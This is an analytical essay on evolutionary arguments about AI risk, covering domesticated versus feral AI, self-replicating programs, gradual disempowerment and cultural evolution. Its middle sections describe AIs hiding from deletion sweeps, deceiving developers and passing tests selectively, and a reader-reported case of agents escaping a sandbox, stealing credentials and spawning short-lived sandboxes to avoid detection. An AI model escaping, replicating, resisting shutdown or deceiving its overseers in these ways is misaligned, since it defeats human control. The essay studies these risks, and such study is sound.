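Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that a population can meet the conditions strongly or weakly, and that the weak cases may not evolve much. The cells of a human body meet the minimum conditions, since they vary, pass on their features to daughter cells and multiply at different rates, but *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* cites the view that they are a poor example of a Darwinian population.

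Boudry and Friederich separate strong cases from weak ones using a framework from Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). Godfrey-Smith imagines a space with one axis for each property that affects how a population evolves. One corner holds the paradigm cases, which can evolve complicated new structures. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, explains that the space is appealing because it has room for borderline cases, while a short list of conditions can't both cover every real case and describe clearly how selection works.

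Copying fidelity is how closely descendants resemble their parents. If it is too low, useful changes disappear faster than selection can build on them, which biologists call an error catastrophe, but perfect copying produces nothing new. The machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, and in cells with a nucleus, repairs generally bring the final rate down to one in ten billion or less. A computer can copy a model's weights without errors, so new variants must come from something other than copying mistakes. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't say whether they will come from accidents or from designers, or whether the changes will be small or large.

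AI doesn't have a single value for fidelity. Fidelity is almost perfect between two copies of the same release, and much lower between a release and a successor that developers train from scratch. O'Connor raises the general problem that one number may not capture what matters about a population. Godfrey-Smith responds by using only rough scores such as "high" and "low", and by treating the space as an aid to thinking.

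A fitness landscape is smooth to the extent that small changes in design make only small differences to success. A population can improve step by step on a smooth landscape. Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) explain in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* that a population gets stuck on a rugged landscape because no path of small improvements leads to the best designs. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to depart from step-by-step improvement. Engineers who partly understand a system can predict what a change will do, so they can skip the intermediate steps and replace the whole design.

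Populations also differ in how much an individual's success depends on its own features. Lightning may kill the best tree in the forest, and if most deaths are like that, the population changes mostly by chance. AI probably falls somewhere in the middle. A model can spread because it is good or because its owner also controls the operating system, which helped Microsoft spread Internet Explorer.

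Boudry and Friederich also consider how traits are passed on. In paradigm cases, traits pass vertically, from a few parents to their offspring, and the lineages form a branching tree. AI developers also copy ideas from competitors, so traits pass horizontally between lineages. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection "loses traction" as this happens. But bacteria also swap genes across lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) notes that this is how some of them acquire antibiotic resistance without the right mutation having to arise in their own lineage. Sharing makes it harder to tell which lineage is winning, but it can help a useful trait spread faster, so it offers little reassurance.

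Boudry and Friederich argue that the most important difference is that intelligent agents direct AI's evolution. Designers influence both which variants appear and which survive, and the choice of survivors matters more. Their argument depends almost entirely on this difference. Dogs inherit traits accurately from their parents, vary a great deal and improve by small steps, so dog breeding is close to a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution in other respects, yet it has produced docile animals. We therefore can't predict whether a population's members will be selfish from how Darwinian it is overall.

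### Domestication

Populations can move within this space, and Godfrey-Smith calls a move away from the paradigm corner "de-Darwinizing". When single cells first joined to form bodies, they largely stopped competing with each other. A cell's chance of leaving distant descendants came to depend on whether it belonged to the line that produces eggs and sperm. The change can reverse, as when cells become cancerous and start competing again.

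Dennett applied the idea to human culture in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). According to the review *Mental Evolution* (2017), Dennett thought ideas at first spread much as viruses do, with people as their hosts. For example, an Aboriginal group in nineteenth-century Australia used an elaborate recipe to make a tough plant food digestible, though nobody knew which steps mattered. Later, people learned to criticize ideas and then to engineer new ones, so culture came to depend more on deliberate design, directed search and understanding. The reviewer complains that Dennett lets nearly every interesting feature of natural selection vary, so it is sometimes hard to tell what the theory claims.

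By the most common definition, animals are domesticated if people control which of them reproduce, and go feral if they escape that control. House cats are a borderline case because most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich think today's AI is thoroughly domesticated by this test. People decide which systems to build, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

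Breeding can select against selfishness. Owners often kill dogs that attack people, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. If developers weed out AIs that seem deceitful or hungry for power, AIs should become more docile in the same way. But some breeders want aggressive dogs, and an army might select the AIs that are best at killing. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

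They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. To show that AIs will undergo natural selection, he uses Lewontin's definition, which is broad enough to include dog breeding. He then predicts that AIs will be selfish based on what blind selection does to wild animals. This is a fair criticism of his evidence, but it doesn't answer his separate claim that competition leaves developers so little choice that their foresight hardly matters.

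Boudry and Friederich point to industries that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and regulators set common standards. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, although some critics predicted that companies would sacrifice safety to build cheap reactors.

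These examples show that competition can reward safety, but AI may be a harder case. A plane crash is hard to hide and easy to trace to an airline, while a customer may never learn that an AI agent broke a rule. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has too many uses for regulators to list every way it might fail, and that developers don't understand how their systems work inside. On the second point, they reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, although potato breeders often produced poisonous plants by accident. They think both problems make AI harder to keep safe but don't give selfish AIs an advantage.

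One objection is that an AI that understood how people were choosing among AIs might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich find this close to circular, because an AI would already have to be selfish to want to deceive people. For natural selection to explain the deception, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without provoking an effective response from developers, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that. But selection can favour concealment without any AI planning it, because even if developers respond in every generation, their screening removes only the selfishness they detect.

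Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if feral AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the survivors might well seek power and resist being switched off. They quote a fantasy by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory and the winners get to reproduce.

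If AIs escaped human control, selection would not necessarily become blind, since intelligent AIs might plan their own successors. Boudry and Friederich take this as a sign that natural selection will matter less as intelligence increases. But this shouldn't be very reassuring, because domestication protects people through both the foresight of the selectors and the fact that they are human, and AIs that designed successors for their own purposes would have only the foresight.

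The gradual handover of decisions that Hendrycks describes would not require any AI to escape. AI could remain formally domesticated long after people had stopped making real choices about it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), consider AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve by natural selection. In their "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In the "ecosystem" scenario, nobody decides, and whatever persists and spreads in an open environment becomes common. The two scenarios correspond closely to domestication and ferality.

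AI researchers already use selective breeding often. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several examples from the PNAS paper. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt use repeated variation and selection to improve the instructions people give to language models. AutoML-Zero started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs, rediscovering central ideas of machine learning.

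The best-known example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a virtual computer that Tom Ray created in 1990. adaptivesoftware explains in *The artificial life lesson* that Ray chose its instructions so that a program would usually still run after a random change. He started it with one eighty-instruction program that only copied itself into free memory, and he set no other goal. A scheduler shared out processor time, and a "reaper" deleted programs when the memory filled up.

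Parasites soon appeared. These programs had lost their own copying routine and used a neighbor's instead, which left them with less code to carry. Hosts evolved resistance, and then hyper-parasites evolved. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that exploited them. Nobody had programmed any of this behavior, and the programs were much too simple to want anything.

Tierra shows that programs can evolve to cheat without intelligence or motives once they copy themselves imperfectly and have to compete for memory. It doesn't show whether AIs will end up in that position, because Ray gave his program the ability to copy itself and designed its world to make evolution easy. Researchers have since run similar experiments with more complicated organisms. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes a virtual world where agents with neural networks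 search for food and water, and their offspring inherit mutated versions of the networks. The researchers built reproduction into this world too.

Because such simple programs can exploit each other, Müller and colleagues think the ability to evolve may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, but it changes the behavior of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria, without any hostility, filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which made much of the planet uninhabitable for earlier organisms. Earlier writers on evolving machines made similar points. *Robot Evolution* warns that robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated as ants and wasps do. *Evolution of Things* (2011) calls for a "kill switch" in case a population of evolving machines grows out of control.

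### Why partial control can backfire

Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population will favour the members best at escaping. This is how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a magazine version of Boudry's views, notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox.

Suppose 1,000 copies of a self-replicating AI are loose on the internet, and 10 of them are good at hiding. A security team deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. The survivors then multiply until there are 1,000 again, and the team repeats the sweep.

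| | Ordinary copies | Hidden copies | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sweep | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After the first sweep | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| After regrowth | 667 | 333 | 33% |
| After the second sweep | 7 | 167 | 96% |

The first sweep leaves 15 copies and the second leaves 174, even though the team works equally well both times. This result depends on the hidden copies passing on their ability to hide and on the survivors being able to multiply again. The team could avoid it by deleting every copy, denying the survivors any computers to run on, or improving its methods faster than the AIs improve theirs.

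Boudry accepts the general point in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a longer version of the letter he sent to PNAS. He thinks that some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them on purpose. But he expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe, since computer viruses have been around for decades without ending civilization and parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

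Computer viruses are a weak precedent for feral AIs. As Boudry and Friederich noted in 2025, most viruses copy themselves without mutating, so new versions come from human programmers. Their history therefore shows that defenders can keep up with criminals, which is easier than keeping up with software that also evolves by itself. The comparison with parasites is limited too. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies as well, but the same would apply to feral AIs only while they needed people to run the power stations and data centers.

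Müller and colleagues also object to comparing AI with farm animals. Breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at getting out of the field, but developers breed AIs for cognitive ability, which may be what an AI needs to escape. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, this kind of selection will make AIs both more able and more likely to deceive people.

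Boudry replies that engineers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This is a good answer to the claim that all cognitive ability weakens control, but a chess program can't use its skill to copy itself or fool its owner. General AI agents write code and communicate with people, and an agent that can find security flaws for its employer can also find them in its own restraints. Boudry is more convincing when he says that being able to escape doesn't give an AI any desire to do so. The HUN-REN statement treats the ability and the desire as if they came together.

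Müller and colleagues propose remedies meant to interrupt each part of the evolutionary process. People would have to approve any deployment in which an AI could copy or host itself. Developers would track adapters (small add-ons that modify a model) and merges of several models, as breeders track pedigrees. Routine testing would make deception a disadvantage for an AI. The proposals also include licensing, audits and staged releases.

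Above all, they want central human control of AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN statement says must be "absolute and complete". This demand follows from their argument about resistance, but anyone can already copy and modify a model with public weights. The same argument applies to their own tests for deception. Unless the tests catch every case, they will favour the deception they miss.

### The exchange in PNAS

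The first disagreement concerned what happens when many people select AIs for different reasons. Müller and colleagues had criticized Boudry and Friederich for assuming central control. They argued that when a model's weights are public, hobbyists, competitors and criminals all influence which versions survive, and the result looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answered that domestication has nearly always involved many breeders, such as the thousands of farmers who shaped medieval crops without a common plan. He thinks different goals should also make AIs more varied, as they did with dogs, rather than pushing them all towards selfishness.

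That reassurance works only if the breeders' goals have little in common. People who want AIs for very different purposes may all prefer agents that finish long jobs without being interrupted, and this shared preference could push every breed in the same direction. Darwin described "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed just by keeping the animals they like. Markets may often select AIs in this way, with people's separate choices adding up to a result that nobody chose.

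Müller and colleagues added that a company may select its AI for docility, while a platform that uses the AI selects for engagement and a criminal selects for the ability to get past filters. Boudry agreed that this could cause harm, but compared it with the tobacco industry, which made cigarettes more addictive on purpose. He thinks calling such AIs selfish is as unhelpful as saying that poodles' genes manipulate people with fluffy fur. He has a point about the explanation, since the poodles' owners choose which traits to favor. But people who want to know whether AI will be safe may not care much whether humans do the selecting, because cigarettes were deadly under full human control.

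The two sides also disagreed about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result on programming benchmarks. Müller and colleagues consider this a step towards the ecosystem scenario because better coding agents also become better at improving agents. Boudry points out that people chose the benchmarks, which largely determine which agents produce offspring. None of the agents reproduce in the wild. He is right to classify the process as breeding, but no breeder has to inspect each new version, so the remaining human control is mostly the choice of test and the limits of the sandbox.

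Boudry thinks that current language models produce only the appearance of deception. They learned from human writing, so they continue a story about a rogue AI the way such stories usually go. Companies retrain models that behave badly, so bad behavior reduces a model's fitness. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that deception, wherever it comes from, gives an AI leverage over people and could help it gain the ability to replicate.

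Boudry returned to the subject in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that real deception has to benefit the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing markings understands nothing, but its genes spread if the markings fool predators. He says a deployed language model doesn't benefit in this way, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That seems too strong, because if a company keeps the version that users prefer, and users prefer it partly because it hides its mistakes, successful deception helps that version spread.

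In their reply, Müller and colleagues also argued that even breeding can go wrong, because people will increasingly have to judge complex AIs by their outward behavior, and such tests are bad at finding rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry answered that breeders always worked this way until genetic engineering. But the consequences of a rare failure depend on how widely people use the product, and a farmer who accidentally breeds a poisonous potato usually finds out before a million people have eaten it. If an AI passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At that upper limit, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the AI doesn't behave differently when it recognizes a test.

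The April paper had asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while people had always controlled AI. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misunderstood their point, which was that people knew about every conceivable route to a new animal-borne disease before the pandemic and could have made those routes safer through regulation. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble. If so, it makes more sense to restrict self-replication in general than to wait for a warning about a particular system.

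Müller and colleagues base their case for immediate action on the precautionary principle. They say that when some experts fear the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that caution can also do harm, and gives the examples of nuclear power, which could have replaced deadly fossil fuels, and Golden Rice, a genetically modified crop meant to prevent vitamin A deficiency. Müller and colleagues quote the version of the principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which is milder than their argument. It says that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing "cost-effective measures", so someone still has to work out what the measures cost.

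They also find it alarming that their intuition agrees with Hendrycks's. The agreement is weak evidence, because they had read his paper and used its arguments. However, the gap on policy is small, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild.

### Escape and reproduction

Müller and colleagues note that researchers have already observed AI systems copying themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They add that this ability did not itself come from evolution, but could open the way to an ecosystem. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask how a regulator would know when an AI had reached that point. They propose checking five properties:

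- whether the system can create new instances of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit
- whether it has ways to produce variation, such as rewriting or merging
- whether rewards, markets or the need to avoid detection select some variants over others
- whether it has access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud computers

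Rana and Singh would have developers keep records of each system's lineage and test whether an AI can be shut down. They would also forbid AIs to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. These rules are more practical than a general call for control. But most are prohibitions rather than measurements, and Rana and Singh don't specify how many of the five properties, or how much of each, would make a system dangerous.

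The checklist helps interpret cases in which an AI agent escapes a test environment. A reader commenting on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* described a case in which OpenAI models broke out of an isolated sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader said the agents stole credentials and set up many short-lived sandboxes to avoid detection, and called this a form of self-preservation and replication. This account is hard to reconcile with Boudry's statement that AI has been under "total domestication" for its entire existence.

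If the reader's account is right, developers can't always contain their agents, and The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) had already questioned whether sandboxes would be enough. But a cow that breaks through a fence becomes feral in the sense that matters for evolution only if it has calves outside the fence and they resemble it. An escaped agent has gained access to an outside environment, the last property on Rana and Singh's list. If its weights are still on the company's servers, the company can stop it by switching those servers off. Even a hundred temporary processes started by the agent don't form a lineage if they all come from the same original and disappear when the job ends.

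An escaped AI could reproduce without copying every part of the system it runs on. Godfrey-Smith counts viruses as reproducing even though they rely on their hosts' machinery. An agent could similarly copy its instructions, memory and tools to a new computer while paying for access to somebody else's model. Evolution outside human control could begin if those copies kept running after the original stopped, made further copies, and passed on changes that affected how many copies survived.

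## The argument that culture and institutions are what evolve

Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller disagree about who selects AI systems, but they all treat AI systems as the population that evolves. Other writers focus on the evolution of human culture, meaning the ideas, skills, customs and institutions that people pass on to each other. On this view, AI matters because it can now store, change and spread culture too. Ideas and institutions could stop serving people even if no AI escaped or copied itself and every AI did what its owner asked.

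### Dual inheritance theory

This argument relies on a theory that comes mainly from two books. In *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman adapted the mathematics of population genetics to learned traits. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed the approach in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In their theory, genetic and cultural inheritance affect each other. For example, after northern Europeans began keeping cattle for milk, genes that let adults digest milk became common among them.

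The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives as typical of the field Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture as information that can affect people's behavior and that they acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other kinds of social learning. Dual inheritance theorists don't need this information to come in units that copy themselves, as memes are supposed to. They make assumptions about how individuals learn, test some of these assumptions in experiments, and calculate their consequences for the population.

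Children get their genes only from their parents, but they learn from many other people. Culture passes from parents (vertical transmission), from other adults (oblique transmission), and between people of the same age (horizontal transmission, as the term is used here). An idea that passes horizontally can spread through a whole generation before its members have children.

People also improve what they learn. A potter might copy a neighbor's pot, find by trial and error that a thicker rim cracks less often, and teach apprentices the new version. Boyd and Richerson call this guided variation. In the Price equation it belongs to the transmission term, because the later version differs from the earlier one in a consistent direction.

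Other changes occur because people prefer to copy some versions over others. With a content bias, the idea itself makes the difference, as when a sweet dish catches on because people like sugar. Conformist bias means adopting the most common version more often than its share of the population would suggest. In a simple model from Boyd and Richerson, if a share $p$ of people have a trait, the share after one round of learning is

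$$p' = p + D\,p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

where $D$ is the strength of conformity. If $D$ is 0.5, a trait that 60% of people have rises to 62.4%, and one that 40% have falls to 37.6%. Conformity therefore helps whatever is already common, good or bad.

Prestige bias means copying people whom others respect. Seeing who is successful is often easier than working out why, so people copy successful individuals in general. Joseph Henrich and James Broesch found that villagers in Fiji who thought someone was good at growing yams were also more likely to ask that person about fishing.

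These rules can be useful even though they sometimes go wrong. A newcomer who eats what the locals eat will probably avoid poisoning, but will also pick up some pointless food taboos. Natural selection could favor copying if copiers do better on average than people who work everything out for themselves.

### How harmful traits spread

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman tried to explain why Italian women went from having about five children each to two. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that natural selection is an implausible answer because these women could surely have raised more than two healthy children. Smaller families therefore reduced their fitness.

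Suppose that 10% of women favor small families and have two children each, while the others have five, and that daughters first learn their preference from their mothers. Only about 4% of the next generation grows up in small families. If women learned only from their mothers, the preference for small families would soon disappear. But suppose that 20% of the daughters from large families change their minds after meeting teachers, employers or friends who have fewer children. The share of women who favor small families then rises from 10% to 23%, even though they have fewer than half as many children as the others.

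If the rate of conversion stayed at 20%, the preference for small families would level off at a third of the population. For it to take over completely, at least 60% of the daughters from large families would have to adopt it in each generation, which might happen once small families had become normal. The preference would find it harder to spread at the start. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman found that copying the most common preference would not be enough, and that women had to be willing to adopt the new one while it was still rare. Prestige could explain their willingness if the first women to have small families were richer or better educated.

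Another explanation, according to *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, is that people may encourage their relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage anyone else. In a village where most conversations are between relatives, this small difference can keep families large. The pressure to have children weakens when schools, offices and migration bring people into contact with non-relatives.

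Small families harm the people who have them only in the evolutionary sense, and many of the women were probably better off. Bad medical remedies, however, can make people suffer. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, modeled how remedies spread when sick people copy other sick people. They assumed that observers can't easily tell whether a remedy works, but that patients who use it are more likely to give up on a bad remedy than a good one.

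In the simplest version of their model, patients show others a remedy only while they are ill, so the number of people each patient converts is the rate of conversion multiplied by the average time the patient is both ill and using the remedy. Suppose, with figures close to theirs, that each patient converts others at a rate of 12 a year and that untreated illness lasts two months on average. If patients who stayed ill would give up a useless remedy after six months on average, each uses it for about six weeks and makes 1.5 converts. With a remedy that halves the length of the illness, each patient makes at most one convert, even if nobody gives it up. The useless remedy spreads because its users stay ill longer and so have more time to convert others.

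Tanaka and colleagues also found conditions that prevent this. Good remedies spread better if people keep recommending them after they recover, or if the illness returns and people use the remedy in front of others again. Bad remedies spread best when tradition or cost discourages people from abandoning them. Something similar could happen with an AI companion for lonely people. If users talk about it only while they are lonely, they will recommend a companion that keeps them lonely for longer than one that helps them make friends.

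Displays of prestige can also escalate out of control. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares enormous mansions to peacocks' tails, because people who copy the prestigious also copy their displays, which then have to become more extravagant to impress anyone. *Formalising prestige bias* explains that whether prestige bias helps people depends on how closely prestige correlates with real success.

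### Gradual disempowerment

Although harmful traits can spread this easily, culture still serves people fairly well. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this is partly because culture has always needed people to carry it. A useful recipe or a good way of settling disputes helps its community thrive, which helps the practice spread. A custom that ruins its community tends to disappear when that community loses out to others. This selection between groups limits how harmful a custom can become, though many cruel customs still survive.

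Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about the economy and the state. About 70% of spending in the US economy comes from consumers, and about 60% of income goes to workers. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which has given even autocrats reasons to educate their subjects and keep them reasonably content. People also steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting companies. But Kulveit and colleagues think that the need for human participation may matter more than this deliberate steering, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

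AI could remove this need by doing the work. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and a company with AI workers would not face strikes. In culture, AIs could write the songs and news stories, recommend them and make up part of the audience. Ideas would then spread partly because AIs can easily understand them and pass them on, so an ideology hostile to people could survive without many human followers.

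AI may also speed up cultural change. Companies already test different versions of a web page to see which holds people's attention, and AI could search for manipulative stories or slogans in the same way but much faster. Societies have taken decades to learn about spam and social media addiction, and they might have far less time to develop resistance to the next problem.

In a milder version of this outcome, people could be rich and human art could flourish, but most of the economy and culture would no longer depend on what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which are producing more elaborate art than ever while having little influence over the countries around them. In a severe version, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities. Neither version requires AIs to be selfish by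 design or to plan a takeover, and making each AI obey its owner would not be enough to prevent either version.

The main example from existing AI is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in Llama 3.1 405B, a model from another company. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that Sydney was an early cultural strain that spread because machines could easily reproduce it.

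Sydney is better evidence that AIs can carry culture than that they can select it. People spread the first conversations because they found them funny or disturbing, and AI companies now usually modify their products to keep the personality from appearing. This human check worked, but it depended on companies noticing the problem and wanting to fix it.

The check that Kulveit and colleagues describe was also limited before AI. It stops customs that destroy whole communities, but the Italian families and the useless remedies show that a trait can spread while it reduces its carriers' fitness or keeps them ill. Radio and the internet had already made it easier for an idea to reach new carriers before it damaged the old ones. AI would not remove the check all at once, because people pay for and maintain the computers it runs on. Culture would have to become less dependent on humans gradually,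 while humans still depended on culture, and the danger depends on whether people act while institutions still need them.

Jedlička (2026) addresses that timing in a reply, *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. People think about what is happening to their society, form movements and fight over new technology. They also react to what they expect, as when rumors that a bank will fail cause customers to withdraw their money and make it fail. Jedlička therefore expects that fear or hope about advanced AI could cause a sudden political upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

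This is a good objection to any claim that the decline will be smooth, but it is less fair to say that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance. They ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance might also fail, and Jedlička does not claim that it would succeed. A conflict could lead to sensible rules, or to governments racing to automate their armies.

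### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore thinks machines have already become more than carriers of human culture. In *Tremes*, she recounts how she proposed in a 2008 lecture that digital information is a third replicator. Genes built brains, which began to copy memes, and memes led people to build machines, which have begun to copy something new. She first called this replicator "temes" and now calls it "tremes".

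In *Temes* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, Blackmore points out that information, unlike matter and energy, can increase without limit as long as there is raw material for more copies. If the copies vary and only some survive, they evolve. Printing presses and factories already make books and phones, and sales determine how many more copies they make. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, she asks whether a machine could "copy, store, vary and select digital information without us", and answers that machines already do.

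*Memes and Tremes*, the Royal Society of Victoria's report of one of her talks, gives this as her test for a new replicator and describes advertising software as an example. The software chooses advertisements, varies them and keeps the ones that work, without any employee having to look at them. But an advertisement "works" if people click on it, so human tastes still determine which ones survive, and the company decided that clicks should count. The process is therefore closer to automated selective breeding than to evolution without people.

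AI gives Blackmore a stronger case because one model can write a text, a second can judge it and a third can learn from the result, without anyone ever reading the text. People still choose the models' goals and pay for the computers, but their influence on any particular text can be very small. Blackmore concludes in *The Next Replicator* (2015) that the new replicator is building its own thinking machines, much as memes reshaped human brains.

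*Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), a blog post by a former enthusiast for memes, dismisses Susan Blackmore's argument about a third replicator as "handwaving" and blames her reliance on replicators. This is a fair objection to the term, but it weakens her worry less, since selection can work without replicators, as Godfrey-Smith argues. The worry depends on how far machines choose which information lasts, and by what standard. If people set that standard and can change it, we can infer little from the existence of a third replicator about whether it will harm them.

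### Cumulative culture and AI takeoff

Other writers use cultural evolution to predict how quickly AI will advance. They start from the thesis of Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate other animals because they learn from each other and build on what earlier generations knew. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, quotes Henrich as saying that this ability, "not our raw brainpower", accounts for our success in such different environments. For example, the explorer Sir John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped their ships in a part of the Arctic where Inuit had lived for generations. The sailors were as intelligent as the Inuit but hadn't learned how to live there.

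Some argue that this makes a sudden AI takeover less likely. Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that AIs that rely on processing power without culture are unlikely to outcompete us. *Limits to Learning* draws the related conclusion that the available data limits the intelligence of any learner, whether a brain or a computer.

Language models largely escape Levy's condition because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The limit on data is more serious, but an AI can produce new data by running experiments or by writing and testing programs. Henrich's thesis can even support the opposite conclusion, because he thinks culture accumulates faster in large, well-connected populations, and a company can run millions of copies of a model that exchange messages in seconds.

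The "sharp left turn" is a prediction that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead and the methods that kept it under control will stop working. Its supporters point out that human abilities grew very quickly after a long period of slow biological evolution. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) draws on culture to argue that this happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI.

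Animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, so each generation starts again. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about two learning updates a second, or roughly 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one in the same period. If culture preserves even one ten-thousandth of the brain's updates, it still saves about 100,000 per generation.

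Pope thinks AI developers have no comparable store to release. They already put most of their computing power into training one large model, instead of doing millions of brief training runs and throwing away the results. He still thinks progress could become very fast, because AIs may help with AI research or collect their own training data. But he expects the changes to be less abrupt than the one culture caused, and thinks developers could study them with experiments as they happen.

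The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats a change in a brain as equal to a generation of natural selection. Animals also pass on some of what they learn, as saddlebacks do with their songs and many mammals do when they raise their young. If animals were doing this long before human culture began to develop rapidly, something else must have changed as well, such as the appearance of language or of ideas that made further ideas easier to find. The history would then be a poor basis for predicting whether AI could make a similar jump.

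Pope goes further and says that if we understand why human abilities jumped, and the cause doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI progress altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from historical comparison. The objection is a little too broad, since it is reasonable to drop a comparison once we know the original cause is absent, though that is difficult to know.

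AI still wastes learning in one way. A model can learn a user's methods during a conversation, but it loses them when the conversation ends unless somebody saves them or trains on the record. If developers found a reliable way to combine what all the copies of a model learn at work, AIs would have something like cumulative culture. That might not cause a jump as large as the human one, but it would be the same kind of change.

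### AI as a cultural technology

The main rival reading treats AI models as cultural technologies rather than participants in culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use what other people know. A language model summarizes the writing of millions of people, much as a price summarizes the decisions of thousands of buyers and sellers. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier job applicants and the ratings of workers who judged the model's answers.

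The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four authors, explains the idea in terms of transmission. Culture can't pass directly from one mind to another, so it has to go through speech, diagrams or examples. Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes this step, as printing did. On this view, a model is part of the channel between people, not another person-like learner at the end of it.

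AI models can change culture even if they only transmit it. They are most accurate about whatever was common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new cases. Farrell and colleagues therefore worry that models will make culture more uniform, though they think people could also use models to bring neglected perspectives together. The push toward uniformity would resemble a stronger conformist bias, in which common ideas spread at the expense of rare ones, and it would not require any AI to compete with anyone.

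They also expect familiar fights over money and power. Writers and publishers need each other, but each side wants a larger share, and a few companies own the models. Earlier technologies became tolerable partly because people created protections such as peer review, libel laws and deposit insurance. Those protections took sustained political effort, so the history is no reason to expect a good outcome without similar effort.

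In 2026, Farrell and Shalizi restated the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They call it a "category error" to think that large models are becoming self-motivated agents. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions either, yet people who suffer under them have long described them as monsters. On this view, much of the fear of AI is an old fear of impersonal institutions.

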